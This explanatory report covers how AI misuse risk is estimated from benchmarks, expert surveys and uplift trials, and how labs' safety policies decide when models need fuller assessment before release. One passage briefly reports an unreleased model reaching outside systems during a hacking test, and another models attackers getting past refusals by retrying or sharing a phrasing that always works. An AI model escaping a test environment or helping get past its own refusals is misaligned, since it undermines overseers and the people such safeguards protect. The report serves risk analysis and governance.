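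A lead in ordinary work also can't replace a test of dangerous skills. Fable 5.2 completed almost twice as many freelance projects as Opus 5.5. On CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of long hacking scenarios, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.2, the less restricted version of Fable 5.2, scored 76.3% and Opus 5.5 without safeguards scored 67.6%. A prediction of the hacking gap based on the freelance results would have been much too large.

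## Risk models that turn scores into expected harm

Benchmarks, cyber ranges and uplift trials measure what AI models can do and how much they help people. To estimate the harm that follows, researchers also need to know how many people will attempt an attack, how often they will succeed and how much damage each success will do. Two research organisations, SaferAI and GovAI, have estimated all of these. Their work helps show which assumptions matter most, but the estimates are too uncertain to show how much a gap of two or three benchmark points changes the expected harm.

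### The March 2025 pilot

SaferAI's risk modeling began with a single step of a cyberattack. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked cybersecurity experts how likely a criminal group would be to create working malicious software for an attack on a large company. Forecasters in another study had put the chance at 25% without AI. The experts estimated how far AI would raise it, given the hardest task the AI could solve on Cybench, a benchmark of 40 capture-the-flag challenges.

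Cybench records how long the fastest human team took on each challenge, which is a rough measure of difficulty. The researchers chose five challenges, with times ranging from 7 minutes to five and a half hours. The experts had 15 minutes per challenge to read about it, make an estimate, discuss it and revise. They estimated a 30% to 35% chance of success with the models of the time, and a 40% to 65% chance with a model that could solve the whole benchmark.

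The second range is wide largely because the experts worked in two groups, which reached different conclusions. One group thought that many criminals have little technical skill and would gain a great deal from such a model. The other thought that the challenges are isolated puzzles, whereas real malicious software involves many connected problems. The groups' average estimates, calculated from the published answers, moved apart as the challenges got harder:

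| Hardest challenge the AI can solve | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28% | 27% |
| 42 minutes | 42% | 28% |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 39% | 30% |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 58% | 33% |

Between the last two rows, the first group's average estimate rose by 19 points and the second group's by 3, although the experts had the same baseline and the same descriptions of the challenges. Discussion may have widened the difference, since one member of the first group went from 40% to 55% on the four-hour challenge after hearing the others. Only five experts gave usable answers to every question, and some said that seeing the challenges in order of difficulty had tempted them to raise their estimate each time.

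### SaferAI's full method

In December 2025 SaferAI extended the approach to whole attacks. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* describes the method in six steps, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to nine kinds of cyberattack.

The researchers first define scenarios by attacker, victim and method of attack, and keep combinations that are common, realistic and likely to benefit from AI. The nine scenarios range from an amateur who diverts a company's invoice payments to a state agency that steals weapons designs. In two pairs, the scenarios differ mainly in the size of the victim, to test whether AI would let attackers take on larger targets.

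They then split the risk in each scenario into factors. These are the terms of the expected-harm formula, with the number of attempts divided into the number of attackers and the attempts each one makes per year. They also divide the chance of success into steps, using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' tactics. An attack succeeds only if every step does:

P(success) = P(step 1) × P(step 2 | step 1) × … × P(step n | step n − 1)

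The vertical bar means "given success in". Each probability assumes that the attacker has succeeded at the earlier steps, so the steps don't have to be independent, but the experts must judge for themselves how the steps are connected.

The third step is to set a baseline for attacks in which AI gives attackers no useful help. Good data are scarce because criminals don't publish their failures and victims often keep quiet about attacks. The team used reports from police, governments and security companies, mostly from before criminals used AI widely. A specialist reviewed each scenario.

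The researchers then chose a benchmark to stand in for each factor. They considered more than twenty and rejected most, often because the benchmarks used multiple-choice questions or AI graders. They kept Cybench and BountyBench, which tests whether a model can find, exploit or repair real flaws that outsiders had reported to software projects for a reward. Some of the matches are poor. For example, the team linked a gang's chance of extracting a ransom to Cybench because its cryptography puzzles have some bearing on encryption, but solving them doesn't improve a person's ability to negotiate.

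Experts then estimate each factor for AI of different abilities. Nine cybersecurity experts did this for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. Each made up to 50 estimates, covering ten factors at five levels of benchmark difficulty. For each estimate, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence in that range. They revised their answers after a workshop. According to SaferAI, this took eight weeks and cost $10,000. For the other eight scenarios, SaferAI had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer as five invented specialists.

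Finally, the team combines the estimates by Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with random inputs. Each time, a computer picks one expert, draws a value for each factor from the range that expert considered plausible, and multiplies the values to get a possible figure for annual damage. The 100,000 results show how likely different totals are if the experts are right.

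With the best AI of October 2025, average estimated damage was above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. The largest relative rise was in the amateur's invoice fraud. Estimated damage fell in the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts argued that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers, but they also gave narrower ranges than the baseline had, which lowered the average, so at least part of the fall comes from the method.

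No single factor explained the increase across all the scenarios. In some, AI mainly added attackers, and in others it mainly raised the chance of success or the damage per attack. A benchmark that only helps estimate the chance of success would miss part of the increase.

### Ransomware attacks on small companies

In the ransomware scenario, a gang of about ten people breaks into companies with 75 to 250 employees, copies their data, encrypts the originals and demands money. SaferAI's best estimates without AI are 10 such gangs, 200 attacks per gang each year, a 6.4% chance of success and about $0.8 million in damage per success:

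10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

The damage includes about $650,000 in recovery costs and an expected $165,000 in ransom, since roughly 30% of victims pay and the average payment is about $550,000. The 6.4% comes from multiplying the success rates of nine steps. The hardest are running malicious code on the victim's computers (50%), getting in (60%), spreading through the network (65%) and gaining administrator rights (70%). The other five each succeed about 80% to 90% of the time.

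SaferAI published numerical results with AI only from the simulated experts. The next table multiplies their most likely value for each factor, as SaferAI did for the baseline:

| Factor | No AI | Best AI of October 2025 | AI that can solve every benchmark task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 | 12 | 17.7 |
| Attacks per gang per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Chance of success | 6.4% | 11.0% | 14.1% |
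| Damage per success | $0.8 million | $0.91 million | $0.95 million |
| Annual damage | $102 million | about $260 million | about $590 million |

The table is useful for comparing the columns, but multiplying the most likely values gives a misleading total when some factors could be far higher or lower than expected. The simulation takes this into account:

| Annual damage | 5th percentile | Most likely value | 95th percentile |
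|---|---|---|---|
| Best AI of October 2025 | $8.8 million | $103 million | $1.75 billion |
| AI that can solve every benchmark task | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

For the AI of October 2025, the top of the range is about 200 times the bottom. Expected harm is the average of this distribution, and a few very large values pull it well above the most likely figure, so it depends heavily on the experts' most extreme guesses.

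The human experts thought AI would increase damage much more than the simulated experts did, in some comparisons by over ten times as much. Their probability estimates were close, differing by 6% on average, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of gangs, were up to 70% lower. Murray and colleagues warn against using any of the exact totals to make decisions.

### What a gap of a few points changes

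SaferAI converts benchmark scores into estimated harm in steps, so a small gap in scores often leaves the estimate unchanged. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved about 20 of the 42 tasks now in Cybench, or 48%. SaferAI assumes these were the 20 easiest and bases its estimate on the hardest of its ten reference tasks among them, which is the 19th easiest task overall. The next reference task is the 24th, so all models that solve 19 to 23 tasks (45% to 55%) get the same estimate. The human experts judged only five reference tasks, so their estimate is the same for every score from 26% to 55%.

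The rule for BountyBench adds up the difficulty ranks of the tasks a model has solved. The best system SaferAI knew of had solved five tasks whose ranks add up to 113. SaferAI treated this as equivalent to solving the 14 easiest tasks, whose ranks add up to 105 (1 + 2 + … + 14). Solving one more task would raise the system's score by about two points, but the estimated harm would stay the same unless the new task ranked 23rd or harder, which would bring the system to the next reference task.

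We can roughly estimate the effect of a three-point gap by smoothing out the steps. The last reference task on Cybench is the 38th, so moving from the AI of October 2025 to the highest level raises the Cybench score from 48% to 90%. In the table of most likely values, this multiplies annual damage by 2.3. If each point raises damage by the same percentage, and BountyBench scores rise in proportion, a three-point gap adds about 6% to annual damage, or $15 million.

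Under a more generous assumption, three extra points on a benchmark make each of the nine steps three percentage points more likely to succeed, and estimated damage rises by 44%, from $102 million to about $147 million. Both increases are small compared with a range of $8.8 million to $1.75 billion.

But that range overstates the uncertainty about the difference between two models. An expert who overestimates the number of gangs does so for both models, so the error cancels out when one total is divided by the other, much as the effect of which questions were chosen does in a paired comparison. Disagreement about how much damage increases from one level of ability to the next matters more.

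That disagreement is also large, as the pilot's two groups differed sixfold over one such increase. The simulated experts sometimes gave a lower estimate for AI that could solve harder tasks, even though they had been told it could also solve all the easier ones. A rise of 6% is too small to stand out from these inconsistencies, so the method can't reliably show which of two models with similar scores would do more harm.

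A small gap between two models could still matter if only one of them could solve the harder BountyBench tasks. The human experts thought that solving the easier tasks would hardly help a gang get into a network, but that solving the harder ones could bring its chance close to 100%. With the stronger model, the gang's chance of getting in could be as high as 100% instead of 60%, and total damage could be up to two thirds higher. Testers would have to look at which tasks each model solved to know whether a small gap mattered in this way.

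The models also hold defences constant as AI improves. If companies used AI to fix flaws in their software faster than criminals used AI to exploit them, damage could fall even as scores rose.

### GovAI's bioterrorism model

GovAI's researchers start from hypothetical trial results instead of benchmark scores. Righetti asks what would follow if AI enabled another 10% of people with a STEM bachelor's degree to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped produce attack plans that a panel of experts judged satisfactory.

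The model covers attacks by individuals or very small groups. It multiplies six quantities: the number of people with a given education, the share able to make a virus, the effect of law enforcement and other defences, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that an attack starts an epidemic, and the number of deaths if it does. Among the model's roughly 20 million science graduates, the share able to make a virus rises from 1% to 11%, and the share who would try doubles from 0.03 to 0.06 per million. Together, these increases make the risk from that group 22 times as high. In the model, an attack has a 20% chance of starting an epidemic, which would kill about 2.5 million people.

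Six experts and five superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events, reviewed the model and gave their own estimates:

| Estimate | Without the AI help | With both conditions met |
|---|---|---|
| Annual chance of an epidemic, Righetti | 0.15% | 1.0% |
| Expected deaths per year, Righetti | 2,000 | 14,000 |
| Annual chance of an epidemic, reviewers | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Expected deaths per year, reviewers | 2,000 | 8,000 |

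Righetti values the 12,000 additional deaths at about $100 billion a year. The 90% range for total deaths with AI help runs from 1,200 to 305,000. The reviewers' medians are close to Righetti's, but the reviewers had read the report first, so their estimates are only partly an independent check. Past attacks are too rare to show how many people would attempt one, and all the results change in proportion to that number.

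Laboratory trials can test the first condition. By the usual formula, about 85 people per group, close to the size of the trial by Hong and colleagues, would be enough to detect a rise from 1% to 11%. Detecting a rise from 1% to 2% would take about 2,300 people per group. If deaths grew in proportion, this smaller rise would add about 1,200 expected deaths a year. The calculation is crude, because Righetti's total also includes help with planning and help for people without science degrees. But it suggests that an increase too small for any realistic trial to detect could still matter.

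The estimates also assume that nobody takes further precautions. They leave out attacks by states and attacks with agents that don't spread from person to person, such as anthrax. In another scenario, AI also helps identify dangerous viruses, and expected deaths rise to 50,000 a year.

### GovAI's survey on computer worms

A worm is a malicious program that copies itself from computer to computer. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) estimate that two 2017 worms, WannaCry and NotPetya, caused about $1 billion and $10 billion in damage, respectively. They think worse versions could have cost around $100 billion. Both worms relied on hacking tools that a group had stolen from the US National Security Agency and leaked, and both appeared within two months of the leak. This suggests that the main obstacle to such attacks is getting a tool of that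 quality, which Halstead and Righetti call an "elite exploit".

Halstead and Righetti asked cybersecurity experts and superforecasters to imagine that a publicly downloadable AI with no safeguards enabled a quarter of moderately skilled lone hackers to develop an elite exploit within three months. The median expert then gave a 41% chance that at least one worm would cause $10 billion or more in damage in 2026. That was 3.5 times the estimate without further AI progress. The median superforecaster gave 15%, three times the estimate without that progress.

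The two groups largely agreed about the relative increase but not about the level. The experts' 41% is 2.7 times the superforecasters' 15%, so choosing one group over the other changes the estimate almost as much as adding the AI does. In SaferAI's pilot, by contrast, the experts received a shared baseline and disagreed about the increase.

Each round of the survey had only 17 to 21 respondents. They had read an earlier version of the report, which may have drawn their answers towards its conclusions. Halstead and Righetti describe the results as a guide to the order of magnitude. Their risk model multiplies attackers' ability, their willingness and the likely damage. In this model, AI of this kind adds roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year in expected damage from the first major worm.

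The survey also predates Claude Mythos Preview, which was much better than earlier models at developing exploits. The median expert expected AI to meet the study's condition in 2031 and the median superforecaster in 2029. Halstead and Righetti now consider these forecasts too cautious. They find it hard to rule out that a freely downloadable model with Mythos's capabilities and no safeguards would already meet the condition.

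Neither GovAI study gives a benchmark score that corresponds to its condition. A company whose two models score a few points apart would still need a trial, or a judgement like the ones SaferAI collects, to find out whether either model meets the condition.

### Asking about the outcome directly

Companies could instead describe a new model to experts in detail and ask how much damage it is likely to do. The experts could then use everything known about the model, most of which two benchmark scores leave out. They could also allow for reactions that a simple multiplication misses. Profitable attacks attract more criminals, heavy losses lead companies to improve their defences, and governments may step in if the damage becomes severe. If experts agree about every narrow question but disagree about the total, they probably disagree about how the parts fit together, and a risk model whose structure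 is fixed in advance would not show that disagreement.

SaferAI replies that its experts found narrow questions easier to think about. Someone who answers a broad question has to imagine the attackers, victims and defences, and two experts may disagree only because they imagined different attacks. Breaking the risk into parts also shows where the damage comes from, which helps defenders decide what to protect. SaferAI accepts that relying on two benchmarks is probably the method's main limitation and that its models poorly represent how attackers and defenders react to each other. It would like to use both approaches and check one against the other.

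Halstead and Righetti used both, and their results show that direct questions also have problems. When they asked for the chance of a $10 billion worm without further AI progress, the answers implied annual damage close to the historical level, which they put at around $1 billion. When they asked for the total damage from all such worms in a year, the answers were about ten times as high, a bigger difference than the imagined AI made. They found these totals implausible, because the largest worms should account for most of the damage, and gave them less weight.

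Asking experts directly seems better for estimating total harm, provided that researchers word the question in more than one way and compare the answers with past losses. Detailed models are better for finding out why experts disagree. In the pilot, the crucial disagreement was over whether capture-the-flag challenges resemble real attacks. More challenges of the same kind won't resolve that, as Murray and colleagues point out, but an uplift trial could.

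### Safeguards and repeated attempts

SaferAI's cyber models assume that attackers can use everything the AI is able to do. Murray and colleagues left safeguards out because determined attackers could still get around them, but suggest adding them as another factor:

expected harm = attempts × chance of getting access to the capability × chance of success with it × harm per success

Two models with the same capability can differ greatly in access, as Claude Fable 5.2 and its less restricted version, Claude Mythos 5.2, do. Refusals can also outweigh a lead in capability. In an invented example, one model can complete 60% of harmful tasks and refuses 59% of harmful requests. Another can complete 64% and refuses 91.5%. If the refusals don't depend on the task, the share of requests that lead to a completed task is:

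- First model: 0.60 × (1 − 0.59) = 24.6%
- Second model: 0.64 × (1 − 0.915) = 5.4%

The second model scores four points higher on capability but gives less than a quarter as much harmful help. Even if it could complete every task, it would help with only 8.5% of requests, still fewer than the first model does.

An attacker who gets a refusal can rephrase the request and try again. If each try is independent, the chance of getting past the refusals at least once in k tries is 1 − rᵏ, where r is the refusal rate. Multiplying this by the model's capability gives:

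| Tries per task | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.6% | 5.4% |
| 5 | 55.7% | 23.0% |
| 10 | 59.7% | 37.7% |
| 32 | 60.0% | 60.3% |
| 50 | 60.0% | 63.2% |

From the 32nd try onwards, the second model is slightly more useful to the attacker, and eventually its full four-point lead in capability returns. A company can prevent this by closing accounts after repeated refusals. If it stops people after five tries, the second model still gives less than half as much help as the first. Retrying also fails if a filter recognises the request however the attacker words it. But if someone finds a phrasing that always works and shares it, attackers don't need to retry.

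The effect of safeguards therefore depends on who the attackers are. Suppose 90 out of 100 attackers give up after one refusal, and the other ten make 50 tries each. The first model helps 28 of the 100 complete a task, and the second helps 11. The second model is clearly safer if every attacker does the same amount of damage, but the two are about equally dangerous if the ten persistent attackers do nearly all of it. Respondents in GovAI's worm survey likewise expected safeguards to stop mainly less skilled attackers.

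For a model that people can download, the chance of access may be close to 100% whatever its refusal rate, because users can retrain it to stop refusing.

### How often people make each request

Safety tests can also mislead when they give every type of harmful request equal weight. Some requests are far more common than others, and a company's overall failure rate depends on what people actually ask. In another invented example, 950 of every 1,000 harmful requests concern online fraud and 50 concern dangerous pathogens:

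| Type of request | Requests | Model C gives harmful help | Model D gives harmful help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online fraud | 950 | 2% | 6% |
| Dangerous pathogens | 50 | 20% | 4% |
| Average of the two rates | | 11% | 5% |
| Harmful answers per 1,000 requests | | 29 | 59 |

Model D gives half as many harmful answers as model C in a test with equal numbers of both types of request, but it would give twice as many in use. Weighting the results by how often each type occurs corrects the count, but still counts help with a scam the same as help with a pathogen. If a harmful answer about pathogens does 100 times as much expected damage as one about scams, model C's total expected damage is about four times model D's, and model D again ranks as safer.

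A company needs both weights to estimate expected harm. It can count requests on its own service, although the count will miss people who hide their purpose. Nobody can count the requests people make to a model running on their own computers.

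## Comparing a new model with earlier ones before release

Risk models are too imprecise to distinguish the risks of two similar AI models, and companies release new models faster than anyone can run laboratory trials. Developers therefore often begin by asking whether the new model is any more capable than one they have already judged acceptably safe. They can answer this in days with automatic benchmarks, but the answer is much less reliable if the earlier model was already close to being dangerous.

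### From benchmark comparisons to simulated attacks

In a relative capability assessment, as the Frontier Model Forum describes it, a developer compares a new model's benchmark scores with those of an earlier model. If the new model is less capable than one that was safe without any safeguards, the developer can argue that the new model doesn't need them either. If the new model is about as capable as one that is safe only because of its safeguards, the developer can release it with similar safeguards.

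Developers use general benchmarks as well as specialised ones, because models with more general ability usually have more knowledge of dangerous subjects too. But a model can gain a new skill that the benchmarks don't test. If it can now interpret photographs of laboratory work, for example, it may be more useful to a novice than an older model with higher scores. The Forum recommends that experts judge such skills separately.

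If the comparison is inconclusive, the developer can run a bottleneck assessment. This tests whether the model can get people past an obstacle that experts believe stops most attackers, such as a lack of laboratory skills. The standard is often human expertise instead of an earlier model. If novices with the model still do much worse than experts, the developer may conclude that the obstacle remains. The assessment takes between a few days and a couple of weeks. It can miss a risk if experts choose the wrong obstacle, or if an attacker combines two models that would each fail alone, one good at ideas and the other at carrying them out.

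If the model gets past every obstacle that experts can identify, the developer can move on to a threat simulation, in which people or models attempt a large part of an attack from start to finish. AISI's cyber ranges and the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues are examples. In practice, developers often run several types of test at once.

### Distance from a threshold

Suppose experts believe that a model scoring 70% on a virology test could give novices serious help. If the old model scores 30% and the new one 33%, the new model would still be well below 70% even if its measured score were 20 points too low. If the scores are 66% and 69%, the gap is the same, but the new model's true score would be above 70% if the measurement were only two points too low. The Frontier Model Forum concludes that a modest gain far from a threshold may need no deeper testing, while even a small gain near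 one could be meaningful progress towards it.

This advice works only if the company knows roughly where the threshold is. For most dangerous capabilities, nobody has established which benchmark score corresponds to the threshold, and the Forum offers no detailed guidance on when a capability becomes worrying enough to need more safeguards. A company that wrongly thinks its model is far from the threshold will skip the tests that would correct the mistake. Many developers therefore decide beforehand to test more fully after a certain gain in performance or a certain amount of time, however distant the threshold seems. The Forum also reports that developers may deliberately test more models than necessary.

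### The rules that companies use

Anthropic's policy used to set numerical thresholds for when a new model needed a full assessment. The May 2025 version required one when a model was "notably more capable" than the last fully assessed model, which meant either a fourfold increase in effective compute, measured on tests in dangerous fields, or six months of improvements in elicitation and further training. Effective compute expresses a gain in performance as the extra training computation that would have produced it. If a new model performs as well as the old one would have with four times the training computation, the increase is fourfold, even if it came entirely from better algorithms.

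Anthropic measured the second type of improvement in calendar time because it had no better way to estimate the effect. It originally set the interval at three months, but that left its teams too little time to improve the tests. A model that met neither condition needed no further testing, although the official in charge of the policy could still order it. If a full assessment put a model just below a threshold, the same official could also limit the next round of training to less than a fourfold increase. This follows the Forum's principle, because the permitted increase gets smaller as a model approaches a threshold.

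Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Under version 3.4, which took effect in July, Anthropic must publish a risk analysis when it releases a model that it considers "significantly more capable" than all those whose risks it has already analysed publicly. The relevant risks are chemical and biological weapons, serious sabotage by AI systems, and automated research. The rule does not require Anthropic to delay the release. The policy sets no number for "significantly", although it does use numbers elsewhere. One of its tests for automated research is whether AI has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress. The policy has no separate threshold for hacking.

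OpenAI compares its models with the written descriptions of dangerous abilities in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). A model reaches the High level in biology if, compared with the tools available in 2021, it meaningfully helps people with basic technical training create a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches High in cybersecurity if it can automate entire attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

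A High model needs strong safeguards before release, while a Critical one also needs them during development, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, issued in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, says the company decides beforehand which test results suggest that a model may have reached a threshold. The document doesn't give those results, and the final decision is a judgement based on all the evidence.

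Under its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind runs early-warning tests at intervals and sets "alert thresholds" below the dangerous level, so that a model should reach one before becoming dangerous, even if it improves between tests. The company then examines the model more closely. In the first version of the framework, from 2024, it aimed to repeat the tests after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of further training. The framework doesn't list the scores that trigger an alert.

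The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can sign to help show they comply with the AI Act, comes closest to a rule about score gaps. A company may treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model if it foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause harm and knows of no other difference that would raise the risk. The new model must also score no higher on suitable quick benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error. The company may ignore minor gains that don't materially increase risk, but it must allow for uncertainty. If the model qualifies, the company can skip the independent outside tests the code otherwise requires.

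The code doesn't define "negligible", though the result depends heavily on that word. If two models are equally good and a company compares them on ten independent benchmarks, the new model will score higher on at least one of them about 999 times in a thousand.

| Rule | What leads to action | Number | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | "Notably more capable" | Fourfold effective compute or six months | Last fully assessed model |
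| Anthropic, July 2026 | "Significantly more capable" | None | All models with a published risk analysis |
| OpenAI | High or Critical capability | No published scores | Written descriptions |
| Google DeepMind | Alert threshold | No scores in the framework | Fixed level for each test |
| EU code | Not "similarly safe or safer" | None | Reference model already judged safe |

### Proving that a model is no more capable

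Suppose a new model leads an old one by one point on a benchmark, with a standard error of 1.7 points. The lead is far from statistically significant, but the new model could still be several points better. To support the claim that the new model is no more dangerous, the company needs a non-inferiority test. Medical researchers use such tests to show that a new treatment is not much worse than an existing one, and the company would use one to show that the new model is not much more capable of harm.

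The company first fixes a margin, the largest lead it is prepared to accept. It then calculates the highest true lead that is reasonably consistent with the results:

upper bound = observed lead + 1.645 × standard error

The multiplier is 1.645 instead of the usual 1.96 because the company needs to guard against error in only one direction. The new model passes if the upper bound is below the margin. In the example, the bound is 1 + 1.645 × 1.7, or 3.8 points, so the model fails if the margin is three points.

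A standard error of 1.7 points is typical for a paired comparison on about 500 questions. The next table gives the chance that a model passes with a three-point margin, depending on how much better it really is:

| True lead of the new model | About 500 questions | About 2,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 55% | 97% |
| 1 point | 32% | 76% |
| 2 points | 15% | 32% |
| 3 points | 5% | 5% |

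On the smaller test, a new model that is no better than the old one fails almost half the time, so the company has a reason to use more questions. With about 1,000 questions, an equally capable model would have an 80% chance of passing. A model that is one point better would need about 2,300 for the same chance.

The company must choose the margin before it sees the results. Otherwise, a company with an upper bound of 3.8 points could set the margin at four afterward. Ideally, the margin would correspond to the largest increase in expected harm the company would accept. But nobody can reliably convert percentage points into expected harm, so any margin is partly a guess.

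If the company requires the model to pass all of several benchmarks, it doesn't need to tighten the 5% error rate for each. A model that exceeds the margin on any one benchmark has at most a 5% chance of passing that benchmark, and so at most a 5% chance of passing them all. But requiring more passes also makes harmless models more likely to fail. If an equally capable model has a 97% chance of passing each of ten independent benchmarks, it has only a 74% chance of passing them all.

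A non-inferiority test can also pass a dangerous model if the benchmark can't distinguish stronger models from weaker ones. Nearly any two models look equal on a saturated benchmark, or when the token budget is so small that both fail. Testers can guard against this by including a third model they know is weaker and checking that the benchmark separates it from the others.

### How small gains add up

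Suppose a company compares each new model with the last using a three-point margin, and the test has enough questions for a two-point gain to pass. If each model scores two points higher than the one before, ten releases in a row will pass. If the original model scored 60%, the tenth scores 80%, a 20-point gain that would have failed a single comparison. On a task of five independent steps like those in the test, each release raises the completion rate by less than a fifth, but the ten together raise it from 8% to 33%.

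Medical statisticians call a similar problem "biocreep", in which each new drug is only slightly worse than the one before, until the latest is hardly better than no treatment. The remedy is to compare each release with the same reference model until the company has done a full assessment. In the example, the second release would fail because it would be four points better than the original.

Anthropic's 2025 rule compared each new model with the last one that had a full assessment, not with the last release. If each new model had 15% more effective compute than the one before, the tenth would have reached the limit of four times the fully assessed model's effective compute.

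The rule of July 2026 offers less protection against gradual gains. For the comparison, Anthropic counts any public risk analysis, including one in a system card, the safety report released with a model. Each release can therefore become part of the comparison for the next, and a series of small gains might never count as "significant". The company also publishes a broader Risk Report every three to six months, which covers every model it has released, however small the latest improvement. This limits how long gains can build up unnoticed, but if the time horizons of leading models keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will more than triple in six months.

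The problem doesn't arise in the same way for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, because their thresholds stay fixed when they release a new model. In biology, OpenAI's baseline is the tools available in 2021, so it doesn't rise as AI improves. The EU code requires a reference model to have gone through a full risk assessment or to have been on the market before the code appeared. That seems to rule out a chain of models that each qualified only by comparison with the one before. The Frontier Model Forum's description is looser, since the reference can be any model a developer previously considered safe enough to release.

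### Claude Opus 4 in May 2025

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its policy required the company to show that a model was far enough below each capability threshold, even if a realistic attacker removed the model's safeguards and used better prompts and tools. If Anthropic couldn't show this, it had to act as though the model had crossed the threshold.

Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic technical training to make biological weapons. It therefore applied stronger safeguards without concluding that the model had crossed the threshold. It released Claude Sonnet 4 at the same time with the ordinary safeguards.

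The company's uplift trial helps explain the difference. The uplift ratios were 2.53 for Opus 4 and 1.70 for Sonnet 4, both below Anthropic's 2.8 threshold for acceptable uplift, but the trial was small. If the control group averaged 25% and individual scores had a standard deviation of 16 points, the upper bound on the ratio with nine people per group would be about 3.7 for Opus 4 and 2.6 for Sonnet 4. Under those assumptions, the trial could rule out an unacceptable uplift for Sonnet 4 but not for Opus 4.

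Anthropic also used other tests and did not base its decision on this calculation. But the example shows why a rule based on what a company can rule out leads to different decisions from a rule based on the measured result alone, under which both models were acceptable.

A company can also change the safeguards it requires once a model reaches a threshold. Eight days before the release, Anthropic revised its policy so that the stronger security standard no longer had to protect the model against sophisticated insiders. It argued that the few employees who might be able to steal a model didn't significantly affect the risk. Even if that is right, a change this close to release shows why outsiders need to follow the required safeguards as well as the thresholds.

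### GPT-6 Astra in August and September 2026

OpenAI made a similar decision about Astra before its release. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, dated August 7, 2026, it said it could not rule out that Astra had Critical hacking ability. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after several days of internal tests and expert assessments. It had rated previous models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High.

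The announcement contained no scores, so outsiders could not check how close the decision was. OpenAI introduced stricter security, monitored everything Astra did as an agent, and paused any internal work with the model that did not yet meet the new requirements. This pause was narrower than the complete halt in the 2025 framework, which applies until the company has specified adequate safeguards for a Critical model. OpenAI had not yet confirmed that Astra was Critical, though its governance framework describes treating a threshold as crossed when the company can't rule out that it has been.

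According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI went further on August 18 and paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a type of training that rewards successful behaviour, while it strengthened its safeguards and prepared a new version of its framework. An unreleased model had reached outside systems during a hacking test.

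In September OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical. A model qualifies for that rating if it can either plan and carry out a whole attack on a defended network or break into many well-defended critical systems. In outside tests, Astra succeeded on AISI's Zero Energy range when given only a general goal, which is evidence that it has the first ability. But Irregular found that its abilities did not extend to fully hardened targets, which counts against the second. Since either ability is enough, the two findings are compatible with OpenAI's decision.

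Astra was so much better than Sol, the previous model, at long attacks that comparing the two would have led to the same warning as the Critical threshold. For Opus 4, the size of the improvement over earlier models mattered less than the company's inability to show that the model was still safely below the relevant threshold.

### Perplexity as a common measure

Companies can't easily agree on how large a gain should count, because each runs its own tests. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed perplexity as a common measure. Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns from a very large collection of data. The text consists of N tokens, and p is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next:

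loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

perplexity = e^loss

A model with a perplexity of 2 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity means better predictions. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, equivalent to a perplexity of about 2.7, and OpenAI's models began solving open mathematical problems when the loss reached about 0.76.

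Pachocki expects further major abilities to emerge at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. Under the proposal, developers would agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross it until they can monitor AI behaviour well enough. It doesn't specify the limit or exactly what better monitoring would involve. A week later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman also called for limits on how capable superintelligent AI becomes relative to people.

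Perplexity has some advantages over benchmarks. It changes gradually, so it can show small improvements before a model can complete any new task. Developers can also measure it during training, and the Frontier Model Forum lists it among the early signs that a model may need closer testing.

Comparing models from different companies is harder because the companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a line of code equally well, each with a total loss of 9. If one model splits the line into 10 tokens and the other into 12, their losses per token are 0.90 and 0.75. That difference is about as large as the one between GPT-4o and the OpenAI models that began to solve open mathematical problems. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a direct comparison would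 make Anthropic's models look closer to any limit.

Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens would solve that problem, but companies would still need to use the same text, and nobody could train on it. OpenAI measures its loss on private code that it keeps out of training. The Rupture Brief reports that Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied to the proposal in December with Anthropic's own loss curve and noted that the two companies' figures aren't comparable, since each uses its own code.

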